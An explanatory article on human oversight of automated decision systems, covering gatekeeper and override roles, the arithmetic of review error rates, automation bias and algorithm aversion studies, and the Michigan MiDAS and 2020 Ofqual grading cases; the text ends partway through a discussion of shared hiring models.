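# Oversight of automated decision systems: how deep it should go and how much overseers can understand

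## What does it mean to oversee an automated decision system?

Human oversight of automated decision systems means appointing people to watch software that makes decisions and giving them the power to correct or stop it. Public bodies use such software to assess benefit claims, standardise exam grades and estimate an offender's risk of reoffending. Firms use it to screen job applicants, score borrowers and flag harmful content. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps with little human direction, now choose actions as well. The European Union's AI Act and other laws require human oversight for some of these uses. The difficulties of oversight predate these laws, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) points to decades of research on similar problems in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production.

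### Systems, overseers and comprehension

An automated decision system is software that makes decisions about people or actions, or makes recommendations that largely settle those decisions. One example is a program that reads housing benefit claims and grants or refuses them. A program that only prints "recommend refusal" on the file also counts if the official nearly always follows the recommendation.

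An automated decision system need not involve AI. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, also includes systems that follow fixed rules. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* is broader, covering any technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, this includes even software that summarizes a client's file for the officer who decides. A program that applies a clear statutory age limit is outside the directive's scope because it replaces no judgment.

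The narrower definition is imprecise, since someone has to judge when a recommendation "largely settles" a case. An external audit of Viogén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That figure alone doesn't show that the software was making the decisions. The EDPS concedes that officers may agree with a good tool for good reasons, but it advises presuming automation wherever staff rely heavily on recommendations, and organising oversight accordingly.

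An overseer of an automated decision system is a person or body with the task of monitoring it and the ability to intervene. A senior caseworker qualifies if she reads a batch of refusals each morning and can reverse them or have the software suspended. A clerk who happens to notice a mistake doesn't qualify, because nobody gave her the task. A committee that can only watch doesn't qualify either. For example, when England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, it set up an external advisory group with no power to alter how the algorithm was applied. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) calls the ability to intervene causal power, and excludes powers that exist only in appearance, such as a stop button that doesn't work.

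Comprehension is an overseer's ability to predict what the system will do, explain why, tell right outputs from wrong ones and foresee what an intervention will change. Suppose a fruit picker claims a benefit in October. The software projects his last three months of wages over a full year, which puts him over the income limit, and refuses his claim. A caseworker with full comprehension of this case would predict the refusal, identify the projection as its cause and recognise that the law entitles him to the money. She would also foresee that switching to a twelve-month average would help seasonal workers but lead to refusals for people who lost a steady job in the summer.

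A person can have one of these abilities without the others. A caseworker with long experience may predict refusals very well without knowing what causes them. Researchers who study explanations of AI models usually test prediction, and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes the two standard forms of the test. In forward simulation, a person receives an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees the input, the output and the explanation, and predicts the model's output for an altered input. Someone could pass both tests and still not know which outputs are wrong.

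How much an overseer needs to understand depends on the job. Sterz and colleagues ask for "epistemic access", which means that the overseer knows what the system is doing, what could go wrong, what interventions are available and what each would do. They require only enough knowledge to achieve the goal of the oversight. An overseer needs to understand very little to halt a system that has begun to refuse everybody, but a good deal more to repair its income rule.

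None of this guarantees that the overseer does any good, so the EDPS also demands that oversight be "meaningful" and "effective". It is meaningful if the person's active involvement improves the quality of the system's decisions rather than being a formality. It is effective if it tangibly improves outcomes by preventing or mitigating harm, promoting fairness, and making decisions better, more reliable and more accountable. The two definitions overlap heavily, and Sterz and colleagues treat the words as synonyms.

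A more important difference is what an inspector would check under each approach. The EDPS definitions are based on results, which an agency can establish only by comparing its decisions with those it would have issued without the overseer. Sterz and colleagues instead look at whether the overseer has causal power, epistemic access, self-control (including the ability to stay attentive) and intentions that fit the role. An agency can check most of these conditions before the system goes live, but it then has to trust that they will produce the results.

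The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) also limits what anyone should expect of overseers. If a system needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm, its design is at fault, and it should not be used until its developers have dealt with the risks. The checklist gives no numerical threshold for "frequent".

### What to examine, and how deeply

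A demand for "more oversight" can concern what overseers examine or how deeply they examine it. Decision-level oversight means checking single decisions, before or after they take effect, while system-level oversight means checking the rules, error rates, patterns and effects of the system as a whole. Depth is how many decisions overseers examine and in how much detail. Detail varies at both levels, from a glance at a decision's outcome to a study of how that decision affects others.

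| Detail | One decision | The system as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | Does this refusal look plausible? | What share of claims does the software refuse, by month and district? |
| Reasons | Which rule led to the refusal? | Which rules account for most refusals? |
| Input data | Are this claimant's wages correct? | Does the wage register miss some kinds of employer? |
| Model | How did the software turn these facts into a refusal? | How often does it err, and for which groups? |
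| Effects on other decisions | Did the refusal trigger a debt check on this claimant? | How do refusals feed into later debt and fraud decisions? |

People easily confuse how much of a system a review covers with how closely it examines what it covers. A reviewer who traces a single file down to the pay slips may know nothing about the refusal rate, while an analyst with a chart of refusal rates is examining the whole system, but only superficially.

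Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into layers along similar lines. In their hospital example, a radiologist doing real-time oversight corrects the AI-written report on one patient. A system designer doing systemic oversight monitors the software across many patients, looks for drift (a change in its performance over time) and eventually retrains it. In a third layer, a compliance officer uses patient reports to enforce legal and contractual duties.

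The first two layers tie the level of oversight to its timing, with single outputs reviewed immediately and patterns reviewed later. Oversight often works this way in practice, but it doesn't have to. An agency can reopen single files a year later. It can also halt a whole system within minutes, and the EDPS checklist calls for this "stop-the-line" authority. The timing of oversight and its level therefore need separate terms.

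### Gates, switches and the moment of correction

People usually describe humans as "in" or "on" the loop, but they use these terms loosely. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) redefines the terms causally, by what happens if the human does nothing.

A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without them. Baum and Laux compare this person to a gate. If the system can decide without the human, but the human can prevent, change or override the result, the human is on the loop. This person is like a switch that can redirect the process.

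The line falls between levels 5 and 6 on an established scale of automation. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if a human approves; at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto and then acts. Moving from level 5 to level 6 reverses what happens when the human does nothing, although the scale treats it as one more small increase in machine authority. If the reviewer goes home ill, every letter is held at level 5 but sent at level 6 once the time to veto runs out.

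A gate is worthless as a safeguard if the person who must approve each decision clicks "approve" without reading. That person is in the loop but oversees nothing. Baum and Laux reserve the term "human overseer" for someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor the operation consciously and to intervene so as to reduce risks substantially. They always treat this as a switch role. A gatekeeper can also hold it, but then has a conflict of interest, because they are monitoring a process they take part in. Baum and Laux note that legal writing often equates oversight with any human presence in the chain of decision. This wider use is too common to ignore, and a gatekeeper who reads the files and can refuse is an overseer in the ordinary sense.

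People on the loop can act at three different times. In the synchronous form, they watch the system at work and can step in before an output takes effect, however much time passes first. If the agency holds all refusals until Friday and a reviewer goes through the batch before the letters leave, this is still synchronous; Baum and Laux call it "synchronous with latency". In the asynchronous form, people go through logs or audits after the event and then adjust the system's settings or have it retrained. In the anticipatory form, they set limits before the system runs, for instance by forbidding it to refuse any claim from a household with a newborn. Setting limits counts as oversight, rather than ordinary design, only if people can revise them in light of what the system does.

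Only synchronous correction can change the decision at hand. A refusal takes effect when the letter goes out or the payment stops, so a correction must come before then and address that specific refusal. An audit comes too late. A limit set in advance comes early enough, but it applies to a whole class of decisions rather than to one claimant's case. Audits and advance limits both act on the process that produces later decisions.

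An agency that finds a wrongful refusal in its June audit can pay the claimant what she was owed as well as correct the rule for July. Sterz and colleagues list the reversal of faulty decisions among an overseer's powers. On the causal account, though, the repayment is best read as a second decision that repairs some of the damage from the first, which may already have cost her a month's rent. Decision-level oversight thus includes both prevention and repair, but a correction prevents damage only if it is made in time.

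The labels apply to individual decisions rather than whole jobs. In an example from Baum and Laux, a self-driving car needs its driver to confirm each lane change, chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes by itself in an emergency. The driver is a gate for lane changes and a synchronous switch for the route. Emergency braking happens too fast for either role, but a human may be able to adjust its sensitivity beforehand, which is anticipatory control.

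*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) presents a rival scheme as the one the field uses. This scheme adds a human "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. The role combines what Baum and Laux call the anticipatory and asynchronous forms of oversight. According to the book, it scales well, but the person in it notices harm to individuals late, which is consistent with the causal analysis.

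### The arithmetic of checking everything

An invented benefits agency gives a feel for the quantities. Its software issues 1,000,000 decisions a year, and 5% of them, or 50,000, are wrong. A review takes 12 minutes, and reviewers catch half of the errors they meet. (How well real reviewers do is a matter for experiments; one half is an assumption.)

Reviewing every decision takes 200,000 hours, which is a year's work for about 120 full-time staff at 1,650 hours each. They catch 25,000 errors and leave another 25,000, provided they never change a right decision to a wrong one. On average, a reviewer spends eight hours checking forty files to catch one of the two errors in them.

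If the agency makes its reviewers a gate, no letter can go out without them, so it has to pay for all of this. If it makes them a switch, it can choose which files they open, and the rest go out unread. The calculation also doesn't show how the errors arise. If 10,000 of the 50,000 errors came from one faulty income rule, fixing that rule once would prevent them next year, but somebody would first have to notice it.

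### Where understanding may run out

Decisions are interdependent when the correctness or effect of one depends on others, made by the same system or a different one. Suppose the agency also allots 5,000 places on a training course. A reviewer who gives a place to a wrongly rejected applicant has to take it from someone else, so he needs to know more than her file contains. *Your Recourse, My Loss?* (2025) analyses this problem in algorithmic recourse, the practice of telling rejected people what they could change to get a better result. When capacity is limited, people who follow the recommendations compete for the same places, so helping one person becomes a question of how to allocate places across a population. Decisions can also depend on earlier ones. If one program records the wrong household size and a second correctly calculates a benefit from it, a reviewer of the second decision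 will find no error.

Deeper oversight requires more understanding, which people may not have. Lisanne Bainbridge described an early version of this problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which the EDPS quotes at length. Organisations install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. She called the monitor's task "impossible" and thought a person could at most judge whether the results looked acceptable.

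Gaube and colleagues are less categorical, but they list several obstacles: people reason with shortcuts, explanations of a system's outputs don't guarantee that anyone understands the system, and systems with interacting parts can behave in ways that are hard to interpret. Oversight also gets harder as the volume of decisions grows. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which software acts faster and at greater scale than its overseers can follow, and warns that systems can reach this point unnoticed, long before anything visibly fails.

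The invented agency could respond by doubling each review to 24 minutes, which would take about 240 staff. Reviewers would spend the extra time on the wage data, the income rule and the other claims on the same budget. They would find more errors only if they could understand what they were examining.

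## Can people catch wrong decisions one at a time?

Checking decisions one at a time has clear benefits for the fruit picker. If a caseworker reviews his file and catches the mistake before the refusal letter goes out, he doesn't miss a rent payment. She can use facts that the software lacks. For example, he can tell her that the orchard laid everyone off in October, and she can phone the farmer to confirm it. He also gets a hearing from someone who has to answer for the result.

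A hearing may be worth having even if it doesn't change the decision, since people also care how an agency treats them. The other two advantages depend on whether reviewers can tell wrong decisions from right ones. Researchers have tested this with bankers, recruiters, police officers, civil servants and doctors, and most oversight laws are based on a more optimistic view of reviewers than the results support.

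### What oversight policies take for granted

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policy documents from around the world to find out what human overseers are supposed to do. Twenty-three were laws or bills, eight were policy guidance, and ten concerned risk assessment tools that American courts and child-welfare agencies use.

Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does. Green thinks these protect people least, because an agency can avoid the restriction by having someone click "approve". Many also let a person ask for human review, but that person has to know about the right and can use it only after the harm has begun. Fourteen documents stress human discretion. The company behind COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested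 again within two years, advised agencies to encourage staff to override its scores where appropriate. The remaining seven require "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely, though they suggest that reviewers must be free to disagree with the system, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information.

Green concludes from the research on human behaviour that people can't reliably do what any of these documents call for. Police officers in London checked matches from a live facial recognition system and judged three times as many to be correct as actually were. American judges err in the other direction by often overriding risk assessments, typically to detain defendants whom the tool recommended for release. They also often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. In simulated cases, seeing a risk score led judges, law students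 and laypeople to give risk more weight relative to the other factors they were supposed to consider.

He also discusses Bainbridge's point about operators who must check a machine that outperforms them, and adds that judging a prediction is harder than making one.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because a reviewer can be useful without being the better predictor overall. She only has to know something the software doesn't in some cases, such as the date the orchard closed, and leave the other cases alone. Green would reply that people are bad at knowing which cases to leave alone, but that is an empirical claim, not a logical one.

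The evidence is less uniform than Green's summary implies. He counted the policies but not the studies, and Sterz and colleagues, who cover much of the same ground, call the results mixed. Green concedes that child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and that reviewers can do better if they commit to a preliminary decision before they see the system's. His target is also narrower than his title suggests, because he uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgment at the moment the algorithm produces a particular decision. He wants agencies to justify the whole system in public instead.

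### Do reviewers defer too much or too little?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Psychologists who study it distinguish two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. In a commission error, a person follows the system's advice even though other evidence contradicts it. Training can reduce both, but according to the research Green cites, it doesn't eliminate them.

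Experts make these mistakes too. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a randomised crossover study in which 40 clinicians looked for ruptured knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. This is a share of errors, not an error rate, so they may still have made fewer mistakes overall than they would have alone. But it does show that the clinicians often failed to correct the AI when it was wrong.

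Habit may make people even worse at catching wrong decisions. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own research on people who worked with systems that gave direct answers instead of supporting deliberation. They came to rely on the systems more over time, and were less able to detect even obvious errors when the systems later gave wrong advice. The article is an opinion piece and gives no sample size or effect size, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its strength.

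The largest experiment on oversight and discrimination covered here had a different result. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) ran it mainly from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, and reported it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, as a proxy for job performance, and decided how much of a loan to pay back, as a proxy for creditworthiness.

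The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score, while the "fair" models left out gender and nationality. The generic models were about 91% accurate and the fair ones 84.5%, but the team didn't test any of them on separate data and warns that these figures may overestimate their performance.

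1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose between two applicants twelve times. Of these, 460 decided alone, 474 had a fair AI and 477 had a generic one. Their pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had done. The generic AI discriminated, but the researchers warned the group using it that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how each characteristic, including gender, affected an applicant's grade.

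The professionals followed the fair AI and the discriminatory AI equally often, but neither very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they picked that person only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to disregard an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias.

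The AI still changed who got chosen. Professionals who decided alone favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared but the nationality bias remained. With the generic AI, that preference for women became a preference for men, and Italian applicants were also disadvantaged. So reviewers can ignore most of a system's recommendations and still pass on its bias, because small pushes in the same direction add up over thousands of choices. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's summary of the experiment, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

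Gaudeul and colleagues found that a reviewer's own preferences had about the same influence whether she had a fair AI, a generic AI or none. They also say that the professionals overrode the fair AI to suit their own prejudices, but this result suggests a simpler explanation, that the AI added its own influence without changing the effect of the reviewers' prejudices.

The design does leave out much of what an overseer might contribute. The professionals saw only the characteristics on the screen, and the models had been built around the same information. Nobody could phone a referee or question an applicant. In follow-up interviews, 13 volunteers from the experiment said they could assess a candidate's particular situation better than the AI could, but the experiment gave them no chance to show this. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their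 decisions had been right. Few of them seemed likely to resist an employer's bias, since they saw their role as representing the company and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines.

In their 2023 experiments, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc looked for automation bias in how people respond to public-sector decisions in the Netherlands. In the first study, 605 people saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Participants who were told that the prediction came from an algorithm didn't defer to it more than those who were told that it came from a human expert. A second study, with 904 people, confirmed this but found that participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an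 algorithm or a person.

For the third study, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc recruited 1,345 civil servants. They again found no sign of automation bias, and this time they found no ethnic effect either. They suspect the timing mattered, because a scandal over discriminatory fraud detection in Dutch childcare benefits had just made civil servants unusually alert to the problem. If they are right, the civil servants' good result may not last. All three studies are also limited by comparing algorithms with human experts, since people who defer too much to both would show no special deference to algorithms.

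Dutch police officers behaved similarly when researchers gave them a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. *‘Just like I thought’* reports that they trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their professional intuition. An officer who does this may well correct a bad recommendation, but is just as likely to reject a fair one that contradicts his prejudices.

So reviewers can defer too much or too little, and the same person may do both, depending on what the advice says. Telling them to trust the system less would prevent some commission errors, but it would also lead them to discard good advice.

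*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), a critique of the phrase "human in the loop", cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than 100 studies of people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Performance fell in tasks that involved making decisions and in those where the AI outperformed people, but rose where the AI did not.

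This comparison is demanding, because a team can beat the average person and still count as a failure, but it is the right one for an agency that already has accurate software and is wondering whether to add reviewers. As the software improves, a reviewer has less to add and may eventually do more harm than good. Wilson and colleagues go further and conclude that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. That doesn't follow, since a very good model with a clumsy reviewer may still beat a poor model with a skilled one.

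### When reviewers knew something the software didn't

The Pennsylvania case that Green concedes is one of the most instructive because it comes from real work and the algorithm's errors were partly accidental. In Allegheny County, workers who take calls about suspected child neglect or abuse decide whether to "screen in" a report, which means opening an investigation. A tool scores the risk that the authorities will later remove the child from home. For a time, it miscalculated some scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) compares the scores the workers saw with the scores the tool should have shown, to check whether the workers noticed the difference.

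The workers caught wrong scores to a considerable extent. When the score shown was high enough to require an investigation, they were more likely to override it if the correct score was lower. They were also good at catching scores that were too low. When a child's score was more than 12 points too low, they opened an investigation as often as when the screen showed a mandatory case. They opened investigations in around 30% of the cases with the very lowest scores.

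The workers had other information about the families that the fault in the score had not affected. Advocates of individual review expect reviewers to have this advantage, and the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment didn't have it. However, the study defined success as agreement with the score the tool should have produced, which isn't necessarily the truth about the child.

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found a second favourable result in recruiting, where candidate lists were fairest by gender when recruiters and AI worked together. Together with the Joint Research Centre's findings, this suggests that the effect of human involvement on discrimination depends on the particular reviewers and software and how their biases combine, so an agency can't assume that those biases will cancel out.

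### What wrong overrides cost

Reviewers who change decisions will sometimes change correct ones. The invented benefits agency looked good partly because its reviewers never made this mistake. If they made it even occasionally, the results would be very different.

Reviewing every decision can increase the number of errors, even if the reviewer is usually right. For example, if 50 of 1,000 decisions are wrong and a reviewer corrects half of the errors, 25 remain. If she also wrongly overturns 5% of the 950 correct decisions, she adds 47.5 errors on average. The total is then 72.5, so her review raises the error rate from 5% to 7.25%.

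The general condition needs three quantities. Let p be the share of the system's decisions that are wrong. Let h, the hit rate, be the share of those wrong decisions that the reviewer corrects, and let f, the false override rate, be the share of right decisions that she replaces with wrong ones. After review, the share of wrong decisions is

p(1 − h) + (1 − p)f.

The first term is the errors she missed and the second is the errors she made. Review reduces the error rate only if this sum is smaller than p, and subtracting p(1 − h) from both sides gives

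p·h > (1 − p)·f.

The reviewer must remove more errors than she adds. Since right decisions usually far outnumber wrong ones, f has to be much smaller than h. The following table shows how much smaller f must be if she catches half of the errors.

| Share of decisions that are wrong (p) | Right decisions for each wrong one | Highest false override rate at which review still breaks even |
|---|---|---|
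| 1% | 99 | 0.5% |
| 5% | 19 | 2.6% |
| 20% | 4 | 12.5% |
| 50% | 1 | 50% |

When every decision is a yes or no, this condition means that review reduces errors if and only if more than half of the overrides are right. In the example, only 25 of 72.5 overrides are right, or about 34%. An agency could therefore check whether reviewers are helping by having a second, more thorough team re-examine a random sample of overrides, without having to find the errors the reviewers missed.

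Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals in noise, explains why a reviewer can't simply choose a high h and a low f. Each file looks suspicious to her to some degree. Wrong decisions look more suspicious on average than right ones, but the two groups overlap. Her sensitivity is the distance between the group averages, and better information or skill can increase it. Her criterion is how suspicious a file must look before she overrides the decision. Changing the criterion moves h and f in the same direction, so she can't catch more errors this way without also overturning more right decisions.

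If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for correct and wrong decisions, as textbooks assume, the reviewer in the example has a sensitivity of about 1.64 standard deviations. With one wrong decision in twenty, she would leave the fewest errors by overriding only the most suspicious files, which would correct about 8 of the 50 errors and create about 4 new ones. The agency would go from 50 errors to 46 after 200 hours of work at 12 minutes a file. To do much better, she would have to get better at telling correct decisions from wrong ones, because trying harder to find fault would only move her criterion.

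Some errors are often worse than others, and counting them ignores the difference. Suppose the 1,000 decisions are all refusals. Each error the reviewer corrects gives a claimant money she is entitled to, and each error the reviewer creates pays somebody who isn't entitled. In the original example, review still does more good than harm if a wrongful refusal is more than 1.9 times as bad as a wrongful payment (47.5 divided by 25), and many people would say that it is. Whether review is worthwhile therefore depends on which kinds of error the reviewer corrects and creates, as well as on the rise in the error rate to 7.25%.

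All of this assumes that someone knows which decisions were wrong. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) questions whether anyone knows this when the issue is fairness. The maker of a hiring system may use one statistical measure of fairness, but an overseer protecting a candidate's fundamental rights would have to apply EU non-discrimination law, which has relied less on statistics than on context and judicial intuition. Two competent lawyers might disagree about whether a particular rejection was discriminatory, and therefore about whether overturning it was a hit or a false override.

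### Why rare errors slip past

So far h, the share of errors a reviewer catches, has been a fixed number. Experiments on visual search suggest that it falls when errors become rare.

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner published an experiment in which people looked for a tool among other objects in cluttered images, a task modelled loosely on baggage screening. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The tools were less common in the last condition but no harder to see.

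Radiologists show the same pattern. In 2013 Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe had radiologists read the same set of mammograms twice. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers when the images were mixed into a screening service's ordinary workload, where cancer is rare, and 12% when half of the images in a session showed cancer.

This happens for at least two reasons. People who rarely find anything start to require stronger evidence before they say "yes", which is the criterion shift described above. They also learn that "no" is almost always right, so they stop searching sooner.

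A third possibility is that people answer too fast. In a 2007 experiment, Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff let participants correct their last response, and the effect of rarity largely disappeared. This suggests that participants had often seen the target a moment after pressing the wrong key. In later work with more realistic baggage images, people missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves. Like Fleck and Mitroff's participants, reviewers who can reopen a file have a chance to correct mistakes, and reading a benefit claim takes much longer than scanning a picture. The effect may therefore differ in size in casework, although both of the main explanations apply there too.

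*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) extends the finding to people who label images for AI systems. As targets became more common, labellers missed a smaller share of them but raised false alarms more often. In one of its studies, individual labellers missed more than half of the targets when only 10% of the images contained one.

Adding more labellers usually helped, but not there. If each of three people independently misses 40% of the targets, a majority vote misses about 35%. If each misses 55%, the majority misses about 57%, because each person is more likely to miss a target than to catch it. An agency that has two colleagues vote on every override may therefore get worse at catching the errors its reviewers tend to miss.

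When errors are rarer, it is also harder for a reviewer to break even, because there are fewer errors to catch and she catches a smaller share of them. Suppose the benefits agency improves its software until only 1% of decisions are wrong, and the reviewer's hit rate drops from 50% to 30% because she now sees so few errors. She used to break even with a false override rate of 2.6%, but now she has to keep it to 0.3%, or three wrong overrides per thousand correct decisions. Her new reluctance to override helps, since it reduces false overrides as well as hits. But as the software improves, her best strategy gets closer to approving everything.

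### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan, by contrast, ran a system that was usually wrong. In October 2013 its Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to look for fraud. Claimants later sued, and in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019) a federal appeals court set out their account of how it worked. MiDAS compared workers' reports with their employers'. It could spread a person's earnings evenly across a three-month period, including weeks in which she had earned nothing, so someone who had worked in January and honestly claimed benefits in March appeared to have concealed wages. The system then sent her a questionnaire. If she didn't answer within ten days, it could find her guilty of fraud before any official had looked at the case.

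The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from the period between October 2013 and August 2015, and released the results in 2017. MiDAS had made 40,195 of them with no human involvement, and 85% of these were wrong. Staff had played some part in the other 22,589, and 44% of those were wrong. (An often-quoted figure of 93% comes from an earlier review of 22,427 fully automated findings.)

Human involvement appears to have halved the error rate, and it probably did help. But with 85% of findings wrong, even a careless reviewer would almost certainly have reduced the number of errors. If she cleared half of the people MiDAS had falsely accused, there would be fewer errors overall even if she also cleared everyone it had correctly accused.

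It is much harder to say how much the staff helped. Nobody assigned cases to them at random, so the ones they handled may have differed from the start. If the two groups of cases had been alike, and the staff had let every correct finding stand, they would have had to catch about 86% of the false accusations to bring the error rate down from 85% to 44%. That would be remarkable compared with the results of the experiments, so differences between the cases probably explain part of the gap. Playing "some part" in a case could also have meant anything from a full investigation to a glance at a form. Because the review covered only findings of fraud, it can't show how much real fraud the staff or the software missed.

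The cases that staff handled still produced almost 10,000 wrong findings. Each could lead to a demand to repay benefits, with a penalty of up to four times the amount.

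## Which failures does no single decision show?

Suppose the invented benefits agency hires a reviewer who knows everything about each file, corrects every wrong decision she reads, and leaves every right one alone. She still can't protect claimants from every failure, because she reads decisions one at a time and some failures lie in how decisions relate to each other.

Decisions can depend on one another in at least four ways. People may compete for a limited number of places or grades. Many organisations may use the same model. A system's past decisions may shape the data it learns from later. And a series of decisions may treat one group worse than another, even though each decision looks defensible on its own. Several of these can occur together when AI agents act on one another's outputs.

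### Grades that depended on classmates

When there is a quota or a ranking, each person's result depends directly on other people's, as with the agency's 5,000 training places. The reviewer can check from one file whether an applicant meets the conditions, but not whether she deserves a place more than the people who have one.

In 2020 England graded its school-leavers in a similar way. The government had cancelled the summer exams because of the coronavirus, so Ofqual needed another basis for A-level grades, which largely determine who gets into which university. Its interim report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), describes the method. For each subject, teachers submitted the grade each pupil would probably have achieved and ranked the pupils within each grade. The teachers' grades were too generous to use directly, because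 they would have raised the share of A* grades, the highest, from 7.7% to 13.9% in one year. But Ofqual trusted the rankings, since research suggests that teachers judge which pupils are stronger better than they predict exact grades.

The algorithm then predicted how many of each grade a school would get in a subject. It started with the school's results in that subject in previous years, and adjusted them if this year's pupils had done better or worse than their predecessors in earlier exams. It assigned the predicted grades to pupils in the order their teachers had ranked them.

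Suppose a school has 20 pupils in history, and the prediction is two A*s, four As, six Bs and eight Cs. The pupil ranked seventh gets a B, even if her teacher put her down for an A. The perfect reviewer reads her essays and agrees with the teacher. The reviewer could move the girl up to sixth, but then the boy ranked sixth drops to a B, and the reviewer hasn't read his essays. She could award an extra A instead. That does little harm once, but if she did it for every pupil whose teacher had suggested a higher grade, she would bring back the grade inflation that Ofqual wanted to prevent. Or she could decide that the whole class is better than the school's record suggests, which would change other pupils' grades too. From one file, she can see that the B doesn't match the girl's work, but not which of these corrections is fair.

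The appeals process had the same problem. Ofqual kept the rankings confidential. According to Mondaq's *Coronavirus exceptional arrangements for exam grading and assessment in 2020*, Ofqual recognised that a pupil's rank would help her appeal only if she also knew other pupils' ranks. HEPI's *A-Levels 2020* (2020), a guide from a higher education think tank, warned that schools might even withhold a pupil's own rank after the results came out if it revealed information about others.

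Pupils could appeal only through their schools. Under the rules Ofqual (2020) confirmed in June, a school could appeal if it had made an error when submitting a grade or rank, or believed something systemic had gone wrong with its results. *Exams 2020 Ofqual confirms final appeals process for GCSEs and A-levels* (Whittaker, 2020) reported that schools could also argue that past data were not a "reliable basis" for predicting that year's grades. Only this last ground challenged the prediction itself, and it concerned the school's pattern of grades rather than any one pupil's work.

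Class size also affected grades. Where a school had fewer than 15 pupils in a subject, taking past years into account, the algorithm gave more weight to the teachers' grades, because no statistical model can make reliable predictions for such small groups. Those grades tended to be generous, so a pupil in a very small class had an advantage over an equally good pupil in a large one, and neither pupil's file would show it. In its own analysis, Ofqual found no evidence that the process had introduced bias against demographic or socio-economic groups.

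Close to 40% of the A-level grades calculated by the algorithm were lower than teachers had suggested. Ofqual pointed out that 96.4% of the calculated grades were within one grade of the teacher's, but a pupil can lose a university place over a single grade. After days of protest the government abandoned the algorithm and, according to Ofqual's *Appeals for GCSE, AS and A level*, pupils received the higher of the two grades. One pupil's grade could then rise without another's having to fall, but the country had to accept grade inflation.

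### Ten employers and one model

People can also depend on a single model without competing for anything. Suppose ten employers each use software that rejects 20% of applicants. Everyone applies to all ten and everyone is qualified, so every rejection is an error. The employers either use ten models with independent errors or share one model that gives each applicant the same answer everywhere.

| | Ten independent models | One shared model |
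|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants each employer rejects | 20% | 20% |
| Average number of rejections per applicant | 2 | 2 |
| Applicants whom all ten employers reject | about 1 in 10 million | 1 in 5 |
| Applicants whom all ten employers accept | 10.7% | 80% |

One in ten million is roughly 0.2 to the tenth power. No employer could tell from its own files which of the two worlds it was in, because its rejection rate and kinds of error would be the same in both. A perfect reviewer at one employer would recognise that a rejection was wrong, but she wouldn't know whether the applicant had lost one opportunity out of ten or all of them.

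Both worlds are extreme, since employers with nothing in common may all turn down someone with poor references, and few employers use identical systems. To separate these effects, in *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) divide the share of people who fail everywhere by the share who would do so if the decisions were independent. A result of 1 means that failures overlap no more than they would by chance. In the example, the result for the shared model is almost two million.

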